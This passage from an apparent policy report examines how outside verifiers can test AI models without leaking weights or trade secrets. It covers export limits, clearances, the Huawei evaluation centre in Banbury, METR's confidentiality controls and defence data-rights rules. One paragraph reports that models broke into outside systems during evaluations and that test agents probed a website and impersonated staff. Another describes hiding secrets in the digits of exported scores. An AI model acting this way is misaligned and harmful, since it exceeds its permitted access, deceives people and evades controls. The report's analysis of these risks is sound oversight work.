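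A verifier's environment does not serve the public, so its export limit can be low. If the verifier runs its analysis inside and takes out only the results, 1 megabyte a day is enough for 250,000 four-byte scores but not for the full activations of a single token. An export limit can therefore permit summary scores while blocking raw activations and weights. The verifier loses little if it can do all its work inside, including debugging. For example, a lie detector like the one Goyal and colleagues built could read a layer's activations within the environment and send out one score per conversation.

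The limit has to apply to the combined exports from everything the verifier can reach. A hundred accounts, each allowed 1 gigabyte a day, could remove the uncompressed weights in 20 days. A network limit also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a disk, which Brown and colleagues exclude from their calculations.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its weights, as one of more than 100 security measures. The company's systems can block outgoing traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It expected eventually to set limits so low that even an attacker who had already broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. Anthropic gave no figures in the announcement, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for its models.

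### Secrets that fit in one sentence

An export limit protects a model's weights because they are large, but many trade secrets are small enough to fit within the limit. A model's hidden dimension is one number. A sentence naming the change to the training data that made a model better at planning might take 100 bytes, a ten-millionth of a 1-gigabyte allowance. Any channel that can carry test scores can also carry that sentence, because a dishonest verifier could encode it in the last digits of the scores. Even an honest verifier could remember the sentence without exporting any data.

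Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested how much a few bits can convey. A small Claude model generated ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, received a one-bit answer to each from a larger model, and revised its solution. Of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first, it then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But it did almost as well when it answered the questions itself. Using the larger model's answers instead changed the success rate by −4 to +9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, so most of the improvement came from extra thinking and little from the ten bits.

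The experiment is still a reason not to assume that a small export is harmless, since a single bit can be useful if it answers a well-chosen question. To protect a short secret, the developer has to control who learns it and how they may use it. It can withhold documents the verifier doesn't need, restrict reports to an agreed format and have a person read them before they leave. But each of these measures restricts the verifier. Fixed formats leave no room for unexpected findings, and a developer who reads every report can object to its conclusions.

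### Whether verifiers add much to the risk

Developers already share secrets with employees and suppliers, and they sell their models' answers to customers, so the case for keeping verifiers out depends on how much risk verifiers would add.

Publicly known incidents mostly involve these other groups. Hurel and colleagues describe a former Google employee whom the US charged with stealing details of the company's AI supercomputing centres. They also describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning open to anyone. Outside AI laboratories, thieves stole access tokens from Salesloft, a supplier of chatbot software, and used them to enter its customers' Salesforce systems.

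Two leaks of weights came closer to a verifier's situation. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral, which had shared it with several other firms. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who use both cases to argue for secure rooms for audits, acknowledge that neither leak came from audit access. Mistral's partners had the model to build products. Both companies had given outsiders copies of the weights, which a verifier with de facto white-box access would not need.

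Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Volkov and colleagues cite a case in which an outside verifier leaked a developer's secrets. This is only weak evidence that verifiers are safe. Hurel and colleagues say that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models remains limited, and a company might never learn that its know-how had reached a rival. Verifiers have also had little to leak, since most have had the same access as ordinary users.

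The known incidents at verifiers in 2026 raise doubts about how well the tests were contained, but they did not involve leaks of the developers' secrets. Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests by the evaluator Irregular, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed a research group's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. No private data was lost in the second case.

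The added risk depends on how many verifiers there are and how likely each is to leak, compared with employees. As another illustration, suppose 500 employees can reach a secret and the developer admits 10 verifiers. If everyone is equally likely to leak it, the verifiers raise the expected number of leaks by 2%. They would double that number only if each were 50 times as likely to leak as an employee. That seems implausible if they work on the developer's machines under supervision, but less so if they take files back to a small organisation with poor security.

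The strength of the likely attacker matters. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has defined five security levels, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues summarise.

| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
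| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A developer with SL4 defences that sends its weights to a verifier with SL2 defences in effect protects them only to SL2. If the weights stay with the developer, an attacker who compromises the verifier gains only the verifier's permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording every operation and using temporary accounts that expire automatically, both of which reduce the danger further. Developers face a risk from insiders even without outside verifiers. Anthropic's 2025 protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government, and the company said it still had work to do on defences against more sophisticated insiders.

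The risk that verifiers add depends on what could leak. They add little to the risk of imitation, because customers can collect far more of the system's answers. Verifiers also add little to the risk of weight theft as long as they receive no copy of the weights. The risk of leaking know-how is harder to judge. An employee who joins a competitor probably takes more know-how than a verifier picks up in a few weeks, but some verifiers routinely work for one competitor after another.

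The added risk is probably greatest for weaknesses in safeguards. A thorough filter test produces a list of working attacks, and few customers or suppliers would have anything comparable. The list would pass through any practical export limit, and a criminal could use it until the developer fixed the weaknesses.

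## Clearances for people and accreditation for buildings

Some secrets are small enough to get past an export limit, so their protection depends on who reads them and where. Governments have long handled such secrets by investigating the people who see them and inspecting the places that hold them. Teams that check classified defence software go through both.

### How a firm gets to see classified software

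Suppose a small American company wants to check a missile's guidance software, and the Defense Department has classified the code as Secret. The rules for access are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies to the department's contractors.

The company can't apply for itself. The current text of eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires it to have a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, but a sponsor can act while the company is still bidding for the contract.

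The government then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which despite its name is a judgement about the organisation, not its building. The company must be organised under US or recognised tribal law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official all need personal clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

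The government reviews foreign ownership separately. The company declares its foreign interests on a standard form, and the government assesses whether foreign ownership, control or influence is strong enough to make a clearance contrary to the national interest. A foreign-owned company may still qualify under a special security agreement, which restricts the owner's influence over classified work. For a few categories, including nuclear weapons data and cryptographic material, the agency that controls the information must also agree, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system.

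Investigators look into the background of each employee who will read the code, and officials called adjudicators decide whether to grant a personnel clearance. A cleared employee must also have a "need to know", which means that someone who already holds the information has decided she requires that particular information for her work. A Secret clearance therefore doesn't give her access to every Secret file.

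The contract includes a security specification, DD Form 254, which sets out the level of classified access and where the work will take place. A facility clearance alone does not allow a company to store or process classified material. The government must also approve any room where the company stores the material and any computer that processes it. A company without an approved room can work at the agency's site or the main contractor's.

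### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reported DCSA's figures for industry applicants in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June).

| First clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times for the previous quarter, 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, and calls them the fastest in over a decade. But these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For industry applicants, more than half of the wait comes after the investigation. The totals may also be imprecise. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites an earlier review that found several intelligence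 organisations had recorded their processing times inaccurately.

There is no official average processing time for facility clearances. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". Paperwork causes part of the delay. Around 2023, JD Supra reported that DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship packages and 70% of the packages for new or upgraded clearances.

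A verifier who applied for a clearance when a model was ready to test would wait months to start a test that might take weeks. If testing new models requires clearances, it therefore needs a pool of people who already hold them.

### Why a clearance does not open a company's files

A cleared verifier may still have no right to see a company's trade secrets. Three separate permissions are involved.

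| Permission | Who gives it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The government | Whether a person or organisation is eligible for classified information up to a given level |
| Need to know | Someone who already holds the information | Whether this person requires this information for this task |
| Access to trade secrets | The company that owns them | Whether an outsider may see commercial information, and what she may do with it |

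The missile code may require all three, because the government has classified it and the contractor may own parts of it. A commercial AI model's weights are normally a trade secret and not classified, so the developer can admit a verifier without a clearance, usually under a nondisclosure agreement, and can refuse a verifier with any level of clearance.

A developer might still value a clearance as evidence that somebody has investigated the verifier's background, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier will keep secrets. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied files from the US National Security Agency in 2013.

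### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain applied both vetting and building accreditation to the review of a commercial company's source code. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff looked for weaknesses in products that British telecoms operators used.

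Huawei owned and funded the centre, so the centre was not an outside verifier. The outside check came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and from an oversight board created in 2014. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry.

The NCSC sponsored the staff's security clearances. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, all staff needed Developed Vetting, the level that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Vetting typically took six months, during which recruits worked under escort. In 2018 the clearance requirements ruled out a significant number of potential recruits, and one person who had already started work failed the vetting and had to leave. The centre ended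 that year with 38 staff.

The building needed two approvals. British security teams judged it secure enough for the centre's sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Both sides had information to protect, since the staff handled Huawei's designs and knew where Britain's networks were weak.

In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

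One reason was that the centre could not show that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler has to translate it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Huawei compiled its code in China, so to confirm a match, the centre had to rebuild the product from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's version.

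In a well-run software company, such a comparison is routine. At Huawei, build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could turn the same source code into different binaries. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. Huawei and the centre produced a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. Eight years after the centre opened, its staff still could not be sure that operators were running software built from the source code they could read.

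*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records, however, that Huawei supplied eight product builds in 2020 that the centre could link to the deployed versions, and promised to do the same from December 2020 for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain. A match shows only that the inspectors have the right code. The board found no overall progress that year towards the software quality that the NCSC expected.

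### How independent the centre was

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, using staff who held Developed Vetting themselves. It concluded that the controls worked effectively throughout 2020 but noted some lapses. The centre's managing director ran its finances and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei, which expired on 20 December without an immediate replacement. Huawei also delivered six of the centre's nine hardware requests late.

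The board decided that the late deliveries had done no harm. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited which products the NCSC could examine, and insisted that the NCSC alone must choose them. An owner can evidently narrow or slow an examination without changing the report, even when the examiners are vetted and an auditor checks the arrangements. The audit did not cover the centre's technical competence or physical access to the building.

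Staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, so COVID-19 restrictions reduced the time they could spend on evaluations. They used some of the rest of their time to develop tools.

### What became of the centre

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a list that restricts trade with American suppliers. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, in November 2020. Huawei's parent company still owned it indirectly.

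The sanctions also damaged the wider arrangement. The NCSC feared that the sanctions would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some products, and advised operators to stop buying those products. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, and its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced binding directions to 35 operators.

Public reporting stopped before the equipment was gone. The board's 2019 and 2021 reports had no confidential annex and, according to the board, contained its full analysis. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the next report had remained unpublished for nearly two years, and cited a claim in the Telegraph that a government minister had shelved it. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued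 presence* reported that the board's work had ended. The responsible department said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. CorpSignals' company listing *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* shows that the company that holds the centre was still active in 2026, but doesn't describe the company's current evaluations.

A company let vetted specialists read its source code for years, and the board published their frank findings, which is encouraging for AI. But the public saw the evidence only as long as ministers allowed it.

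### Vetting and accreditation for AI verifiers

Government testers of AI have a reason to hold clearances even though the models are not classified: they may need to compare a model's answer with classified facts to judge whether its advice about a weapon is correct. The developer's staff may not be allowed to see those facts, and the tester may not be allowed to copy the model. A room that both sides approve, like the one in Banbury, could protect both the facts and the model.

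Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shifted its focus to national security in 2025. Hurel and colleagues describe both bodies' roles but do not say which staff hold clearances or how much of the testing is classified.

Hurel and colleagues propose arrangements for private evaluators and independent researchers. Developers and verifiers would jointly screen personnel, and a verifier would have to pass a security assessment before receiving access. The developer would approve access on a need-to-know basis and could offer different tiers depending on the verifier's clearance or the scope of the test. Both sides would follow common security standards. OpenAI already vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive models, but Hurel and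 colleagues note that this programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation.

If the developer under examination decides what a verifier needs to know, it could honestly believe that the verifier doesn't need a particular log, even though the log might contain the one fact that contradicts the developer's claim. It would be safer if both sides agreed in advance which records each claim requires and let a third party settle disputes. The NCSC had a comparable power in Banbury, where it approved the programme of work.

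### METR's internal controls

Some verifiers have built their own version of a clearance system. In February 2026, METR, which tests unreleased models for several developers, described how it protects their information. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and begins document and chat channel names with the level. Documents can't go outside the organisation unless somebody has explicitly marked them for sharing.

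METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers. They work on a private copy of METR's analysis code, which other staff can't open.

Many of the precautions guard against small slips. A meeting title on a booking screen can reveal a client, and a researcher who confirms that METR does not have access to one model makes it easier to guess which model it does have. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of mistakes and near misses. It also checks recruits' backgrounds and references, although a private employer can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can.

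The closest equivalent to an accredited building is METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I review, an outside auditor judges whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II review also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, which is closer to Ernst & Young's audit in Banbury. METR also has security tests and audits at least once a year. A developer considering sharing secrets with METR would learn more from a Type II report, but the existing controls go well beyond a signed confidentiality agreement.

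METR's policy protects developers partly by limiting what its staff say. Under it, staff should base comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as a claim that no company has a model close to a certain ability. This is sensible, because such a statement could reveal what an unreleased model can do, but it also keeps some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about it.

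### Examining weights in a secure room

Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors work with a model's full weights inside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built for highly classified work. Visitors leave their phones and belongings outside. The walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, guards control the entrance, and inspectors search for hidden devices. Inside, the auditor can run any analysis.

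The phones matter because a camera can copy data far faster than a person can by hand. By the earlier figures, a model with a trillion weights would take up 20 gigabytes after very heavy compression. At a rough estimate, a verifier who copied characters from a screen by hand at five bytes a second, eight hours a day, would need about 380 years to copy it. A hidden camera that recorded 30 new screens a second, each with 5,000 characters, could capture it in less than five days. Keeping cameras out of the room therefore protects weights well, but it does little to protect secrets short enough to remember.

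The room also needs to contain, or connect to, computers powerful enough to run the model. If the computers are inside, somebody has to bring the weights there and protect them. If the room only holds a terminal connected to the developer's machines, the verifier has de facto white-box access, and the room mainly serves to stop her from recording what she sees. Volkov and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the second arrangement, a locked-down laptop with no ports for copying data. It could be used outside a SCIF, but it wouldn't stop someone from photographing the screen.

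Volkov and colleagues believe secure rooms can be cost-effective but leave the cost analysis to future work. They don't know whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. That uncertainty matters most for tests with a fixed deadline.

### Four hard cases

Clearances work best for citizens of the country concerned who have a willing sponsor. A British university could not obtain a US facility clearance, because the organisation must be American. US personnel clearances normally go only to citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. Reciprocity under the eCFR text means one US agency accepts another's decision, which doesn't help applicants from abroad.

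Allied governments can agree to recognise each other's clearances, and Hurel and colleagues want national frameworks for AI access to be compatible so that verifiers don't face contradictory demands. Since the weights are not classified, a developer could also accept the vetting a foreign expert has had in their own country. Either solution would help a British expert more than a Chinese one. If AI companies came to rely on clearances, the world might have to trust verifiers from a few allied countries.

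A sponsor can exclude a critic by never putting her forward for clearance, which leaves her no refusal to appeal against. US rules allow a cleared contractor to act as sponsor, so an AI company with classified contracts might be able to choose its own examiners. The sponsor should therefore be a body that the developer doesn't control, as the NCSC was for the centre's staff. That wouldn't protect an expert who criticises the government, but a mixed panel that selects verifiers and gives written reasons for rejecting them would make such exclusions harder to hide.

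A small nonprofit that can't afford a secure room may not need one, because US rules separate a facility clearance from permission to store classified material. Its staff could use a government site. Volkov and colleagues suggest sharing existing rooms at universities or setting up temporary ones. The US government can also grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if the sponsoring agency explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

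Waiting for clearances may cost the nonprofit more than the room. If three people each earning $150,000 a year did no other work during a 243-day wait, their pay would come to about $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire basic audit. But they could do unclassified work while they waited, and a funder could pay to keep a group of verifiers cleared between assignments.

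The hardest case is a finding that is itself classified. For example, a verifier without a clearance might discover that a model can describe a working part of a nuclear weapon. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment it exists, even if no government employee produced it. The verifier might then be unable to discuss her result with colleagues, and the developer's engineers might need clearances to fix the model.

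Secrecy about the weapon is justified, but it shouldn't hide the model's failure. Before testing starts, the parties could agree to issue an unclassified statement that gives the claim tested, the verdict and whether a classified annex exists. Readers would at least know when some of the evidence was missing. The parties would also have to agree on who can withhold the statement, since the Huawei board's reports stopped appearing even though they needed no secret annex.

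## Data rights and nondisclosure terms for contractor software

Even with a security clearance, a small company that wants to check a missile's guidance software still needs access to the contractor's trade secrets. Unlike a commercial AI developer, the contractor usually can't refuse, because the Defense Department acquires a licence with the software. The licence determines which outsiders may see the code, and the rules behind it set out what they must promise first.

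### How the source of the money decides the licence

The contractor keeps ownership of its software and grants the government an irrevocable licence, whose terms depend mainly on who paid for development. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, from the Department of War (also called the Defense Department), defines four kinds of licence for software that isn't sold commercially.

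| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change, publish or pass on the software for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Both | Anything within the government. Outsiders may use the software for government purposes, including bids for government contracts, but not commercially |
| Restricted rights | The contractor alone | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify it, and show it to outsiders only in listed cases |
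| Specially negotiated rights | Any of these | Whatever the parties agree, but never less than restricted rights |

Officials apply the test to the smallest part of the software they can practicably separate, such as a single subroutine. The government might therefore have restricted rights to a guidance program's navigation module and unlimited rights to its display module. If a contractor agrees to write a module for a fixed $10 million and spends $14 million, the extra $4 million doesn't count as private funding.

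Government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights after five years. This period starts when the parties sign the contract that required the development, so if the work takes six years, the government will already have unlimited rights when it receives the code.

Small businesses in two federal research programmes get better terms. Even if the government pays for all the work, it gets only restricted rights in their software for 20 years after the award, then government purpose rights.

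Government officials may insist on at least the standard licence, but a company may refuse to sell them any rights beyond it. For privately funded software, officials generally may not make those further rights a condition of winning a contract.

### New numbers for the clauses

The main clauses belong to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and most of them changed number in 2026.

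| Subject | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in technical data | 252.227-7013 | 252.227-7989 |
| Rights in software | 252.227-7014 | 252.227-7989 |
| Duties of a firm that receives marked information from the government | 252.227-7025 | 252.227-7994 |
| Challenges to a contractor's restrictions | 252.227-7019 and -7037 | 252.227-7997 |

The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), a running list of the changes, dates the new text to 21 January 2026. Contracting officers had to use it from 1 February. According to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), the text is a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the published regulation, and formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow.

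The older software clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), defines the licences in almost the same way, so the renumbering matters more to people drafting contracts than to verifiers. Contracts signed before February 2026 will normally still contain the old clauses. The new text also has some inconsistencies. For example, the label it prescribes for restricted software still cites clause 7014, which the same document removes.

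### From the contractor to the independent team

Suppose the contractor wrote the navigation module entirely at its own expense, and the department wants the small company to check it. The contractor first has to claim the restriction by listing the module in its offer, with the reason for the claim, and putting a "restricted rights" label on the software it delivers.

If the contractor omits the label, the department presumes that it has unlimited rights. The contractor then has six months to ask for a correction. It must show that the omission was accidental and accept that the government isn't liable for anything it disclosed in the meantime.

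The department can also challenge a label if it has reasonable grounds. The contractor then has 60 days to justify the restriction using its records, and can appeal if it loses. The department must normally bring a challenge within six years of final payment or delivery, whichever is later.

The department also needs authority to show the module to an outsider. The law firm Foster Garvey's *DoD Adopts Final Rules* explains that a firm hired to help oversee a programme previously could not see another contractor's restricted software unless one of two statutory exceptions applied. A rule the department finalised in 2013 gave "covered government support contractors" access. These are firms whose main task is to give the government independent and impartial advice or technical help in overseeing a programme.

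An independent verification team seems to fit this definition if it works directly for the government. A team hired by the prime contractor probably doesn't, and would need the code owner's permission.

The department stressed in its 2013 rule (GovInfo) that a support contractor can't receive proprietary information until its own contract contains the clause on use and nondisclosure. If the module's owner is a subcontractor, it gets the same protection. Under the Federal Register (2025) text, prime contractors had to pass the data clauses down to suppliers unchanged, and the 2026 rules keep that requirement.

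The government must notify the software's owner of the release, and the company must make sure the owner is notified within 30 days of the company's first access or use. The owner can't veto the release, but it can require the company to sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with it. That agreement includes the restrictions in the government's clause and may add others only if both sides consent, so the owner can't use it to demand the right to approve the company's findings.

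The company may use the module only to advise the government on that programme. It may copy the code only as the government's licence allows, which means a reasonable number of copies for purposes such as backup and authorised modification.

The rules also restrict reverse engineering, such as turning a finished program back into readable code. If the contractor delivered only the finished program, the company can test it but may have no lawful way to examine how it works. The department has to order the source code to get the kind of review that independent teams normally carry out.

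### The standard agreement and the remedies

A recipient whose government contract lacks the clause signs the department's standard use and nondisclosure agreement instead. For restricted software, the agreement limits use of the code to a named contract and bans reverse engineering outright. The recipient must tell the owner when and where it received the code and which government office supplied it. The recipient must also destroy every copy within 30 days of an agreed end date and confirm that it has done so.

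Clause 7994, which covers the small company, has no comparable destruction deadline. The department would have to set one elsewhere in the contract, because the owner can't add one to the direct agreement without the company's consent.

If the company leaks the module, the government can seek criminal, civil and contractual penalties. The owner can also sue the company directly, even if the two never signed an agreement, because the clause makes the owner a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract who may enforce it. The company must cover any claims against the government that result from the leak. The owner gives up claims against the government over authorised releases and must instead pursue whoever misused the code.

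These remedies probably deter a large defence firm more than a small nonprofit, which might go bankrupt long before it had paid for the loss of a valuable secret. They also can't make disclosed information secret again.

### Keeping a verifier from becoming a competitor

The definition of a support contractor excludes any firm affiliated with the prime contractor, a first-tier subcontractor, or a direct competitor of either. A support contractor that has access to the information may not use it to compete for any contract, public or private.

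The general federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which were in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation before the current overhaul, aim to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement and to prevent unfair competitive advantage. A firm that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for building it, generally may not supply that system or its major components. A firm may not evaluate its own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity.

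The support-contractor definition would bar a rival's subsidiary from checking the navigation module, but not a firm whose customers include rivals. Most AI evaluators that work for several developers would also qualify. The ban on competing doesn't stop know-how from passing between their clients, and the owner would struggle to prove where a competitor got an idea.

### How NASA obtains code and design records

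NASA's independent teams also depend on the terms of the agency's contracts. The agency's software engineering requirements apply to contractors only as far as their contracts specify (NASA, 2022).

An older edition of NASA's handbook tells project managers to require that suppliers give the agency electronic access to the source code they develop for a project, in a form that engineers can modify. The requirement covers modified off-the-shelf products and software that never flies, such as simulators and ground control programs. NASA takes this to mean that it gets copies to use at its own facilities. A team that receives a simulator's code can test the simulator before relying on it, which guards against the faults in shared tools that worried the National Research Council.

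Commercial products are harder to examine. The requirement doesn't cover a standalone off-the-shelf package. If a supplier builds commercial or proprietary code into software for the government, NASA tells its staff to negotiate access in the contract's statement of work. It also advises them, in separate guidance on acquiring unlimited rights, to name the source code as a deliverable. These decisions come early, so a project manager who overlooks a component may leave the independent team unable to read it years later.

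The verifiers usually work at NASA's own facility, so the agency can talk to them directly. According to NASA, the team gives its analyses to the developer, who can then correct the faults. A project can't drop the review on its own authority, because the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance makes the final decision on any change to the review requirement.

Two clauses in NASA's procurement supplement have governed how the agency shares companies' sensitive information with outside firms that work for it. Under clause 1852.237-73, a contractor agrees that NASA may release the contractor's sensitive information to firms that provide services to the agency. Under clause 1852.237-72, those firms must use the information only for the contracted service, not to improve their own competitive position, and must limit access to employees who need it. Together, the clauses let NASA share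 the information without asking for the owner's consent each time.

### When the buyer did not order the data

A government can pay for a system and still lack the information to work on it independently. In 2006, GAO identified seven Army and Air Force programmes whose maintenance plans were limited because they lacked the necessary rights in technical data. They included the C-17 and F-22 aircraft and the Stryker armoured vehicle. GAO traced the problem largely to decisions made when the services first bought the systems. These cases concerned maintenance, but a verifier who needs the same data would face the same obstacle.

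The Department of War rules give the government some ways to recover from such a mistake. For up to three years after it accepts the other items under a contract, the government can order data or software created under that contract, and it pays only for conversion, copying and delivery. This right doesn't cover a module that the contractor wrote earlier at its own expense.

If technical data arrive late or incomplete, the department can withhold up to 10% of the contract price. But the rules count manuals as technical data, not source code. For missing or faulty code, the department's main leverage is refusing to accept the software until the contractor corrects it.

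### Which terms would work for AI

The verifier of a commercial AI model rarely has this leverage. It hasn't bought the model, holds no licence beyond the developer's permission, and can't refuse delivery. If the developer supplies a log three weeks late, the verifier loses that time. The defence rules work because the department can enforce its rights as a buyer, so copying their wording into an AI evaluation contract would not reproduce their effect. Several of their terms could still be useful.

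| Defence term | Use in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Use for one stated task, with no competing use | Transfers directly, and addresses the developer's fear of helping a rival |
| A direct agreement that adds nothing without mutual consent | Stops a developer from attaching new conditions after a government or funder has chosen the verifier |
| The owner's right to sue the recipient | Protects the developer even if someone else hires the verifier |
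| Destruction by a fixed date | Transfers, with an exception for the evidence behind published findings |
| Labels that the owner must justify | Makes the developer say what is secret, and why |
| Ban on reverse engineering | Needs an exception, or it could prohibit the examination itself |

The labelling rule would change AI contracts the most. Some of these contracts give the developer control over all non-public information, so the verifier must argue for each disclosure. Under the defence approach, the developer would mark specific items and keep records to support each claim, and someone else could overrule it. AI contracts would need an arbiter for this, since there is no contracting officer to decide disputes between an AI company and its evaluator. The penalty for a missing label should also be milder. Treating unlabelled material as public might work for test summaries, but it would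 be reckless for a model's weights.

If lawyers copied the reverse-engineering ban unchanged, it could prohibit white-box verification, because studying a model's activations to work out how it reaches an answer is close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering. A contract for white-box work should list the permitted analyses and limit the ban to rebuilding the model or its training methods.

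### When the government buys an AI model

Buying a commercial AI model usually doesn't give a government the rights that an independent verifier lacks. Under the defence rules, software counts as commercial if it has uses outside government and the company has sold it, licensed it or offered it to the public. A product that will go on sale in time for delivery also counts, as does one that needs only minor modification for the government.

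The Defense Department normally buys commercial software under the same licence as the public. Its officials may not require a company to provide technical information that it doesn't customarily give the public, except records of modifications that the government paid for. They may negotiate for more, and the company may refuse. If ordinary customers receive a model's answers but not its weights, training records or internal test reports, the department doesn't receive those materials by default either. These rules don't cover purchases through the General Services Administration's schedule contracts, which have their own terms.

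The definitions also fit AI poorly. The rules define a computer program as a set of instructions, and they exclude databases, which are collections of recorded data, from software. A model's weights are numbers that a program reads, so a lawyer could argue for either category. The category probably makes little difference for a commercial product developed with private money, because under the rules on technical data, officials are also not supposed to demand much more than the public gets.

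The government has a stronger claim to data rights if it pays for development. Suppose it pays a company to fine-tune a commercial model for military logistics. If the training produces a separate file of additional weights, the government could argue that it alone paid for that file and has unlimited rights in it. If the training alters all the original weights, nobody can cleanly separate the government-funded work from the original model. The company might also argue that the change was minor and the whole model is still commercial. Both sides would do better to negotiate a special licence before the work begins that states whether an outside verifier may examine the result.

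Rights in test results may be easier to obtain than rights in the model. Under clause 7989, the government gets unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the test as part of the work. An agency that commissions a custom model could therefore order particular safety tests and give the results to any verifier it chose, or publish them if secrecy and export laws allowed. The agency would have to know which tests to ask for, and a verifier who saw only the results would still have to trust the developer to have run the tests properly.

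## Researchers' access to the data of online platforms

A verifier who hasn't bought a model has no data rights in it, and academics who study social media have long had the same problem. They want to know whether the feeds on Facebook or TikTok spread falsehoods or influence elections, but most of the evidence is on the companies' servers. Companies and lawmakers have tried five ways of giving researchers access.

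| Form of access | What the researcher gets | Who decides what the data include | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open interface | Public posts and statistics, fetched automatically | The company | The company closes it or raises the price |
| Curated dataset | Tables that the company has prepared | The company, sometimes with academics | The company stops updating it |
| Clean room | Permission to analyse data in a controlled environment, without a copy to take away | Whoever sets the terms of access | The operator closes the account |
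| Collaboration by invitation | Data and experiments for a joint project | The company and the academics it works with | The project finishes and the company doesn't repeat it |
| Legal right | Data that a regulator requires the company to provide | The regulator, after hearing any objections | The date in the request passes, or the regulator withdraws access |

### Open interfaces

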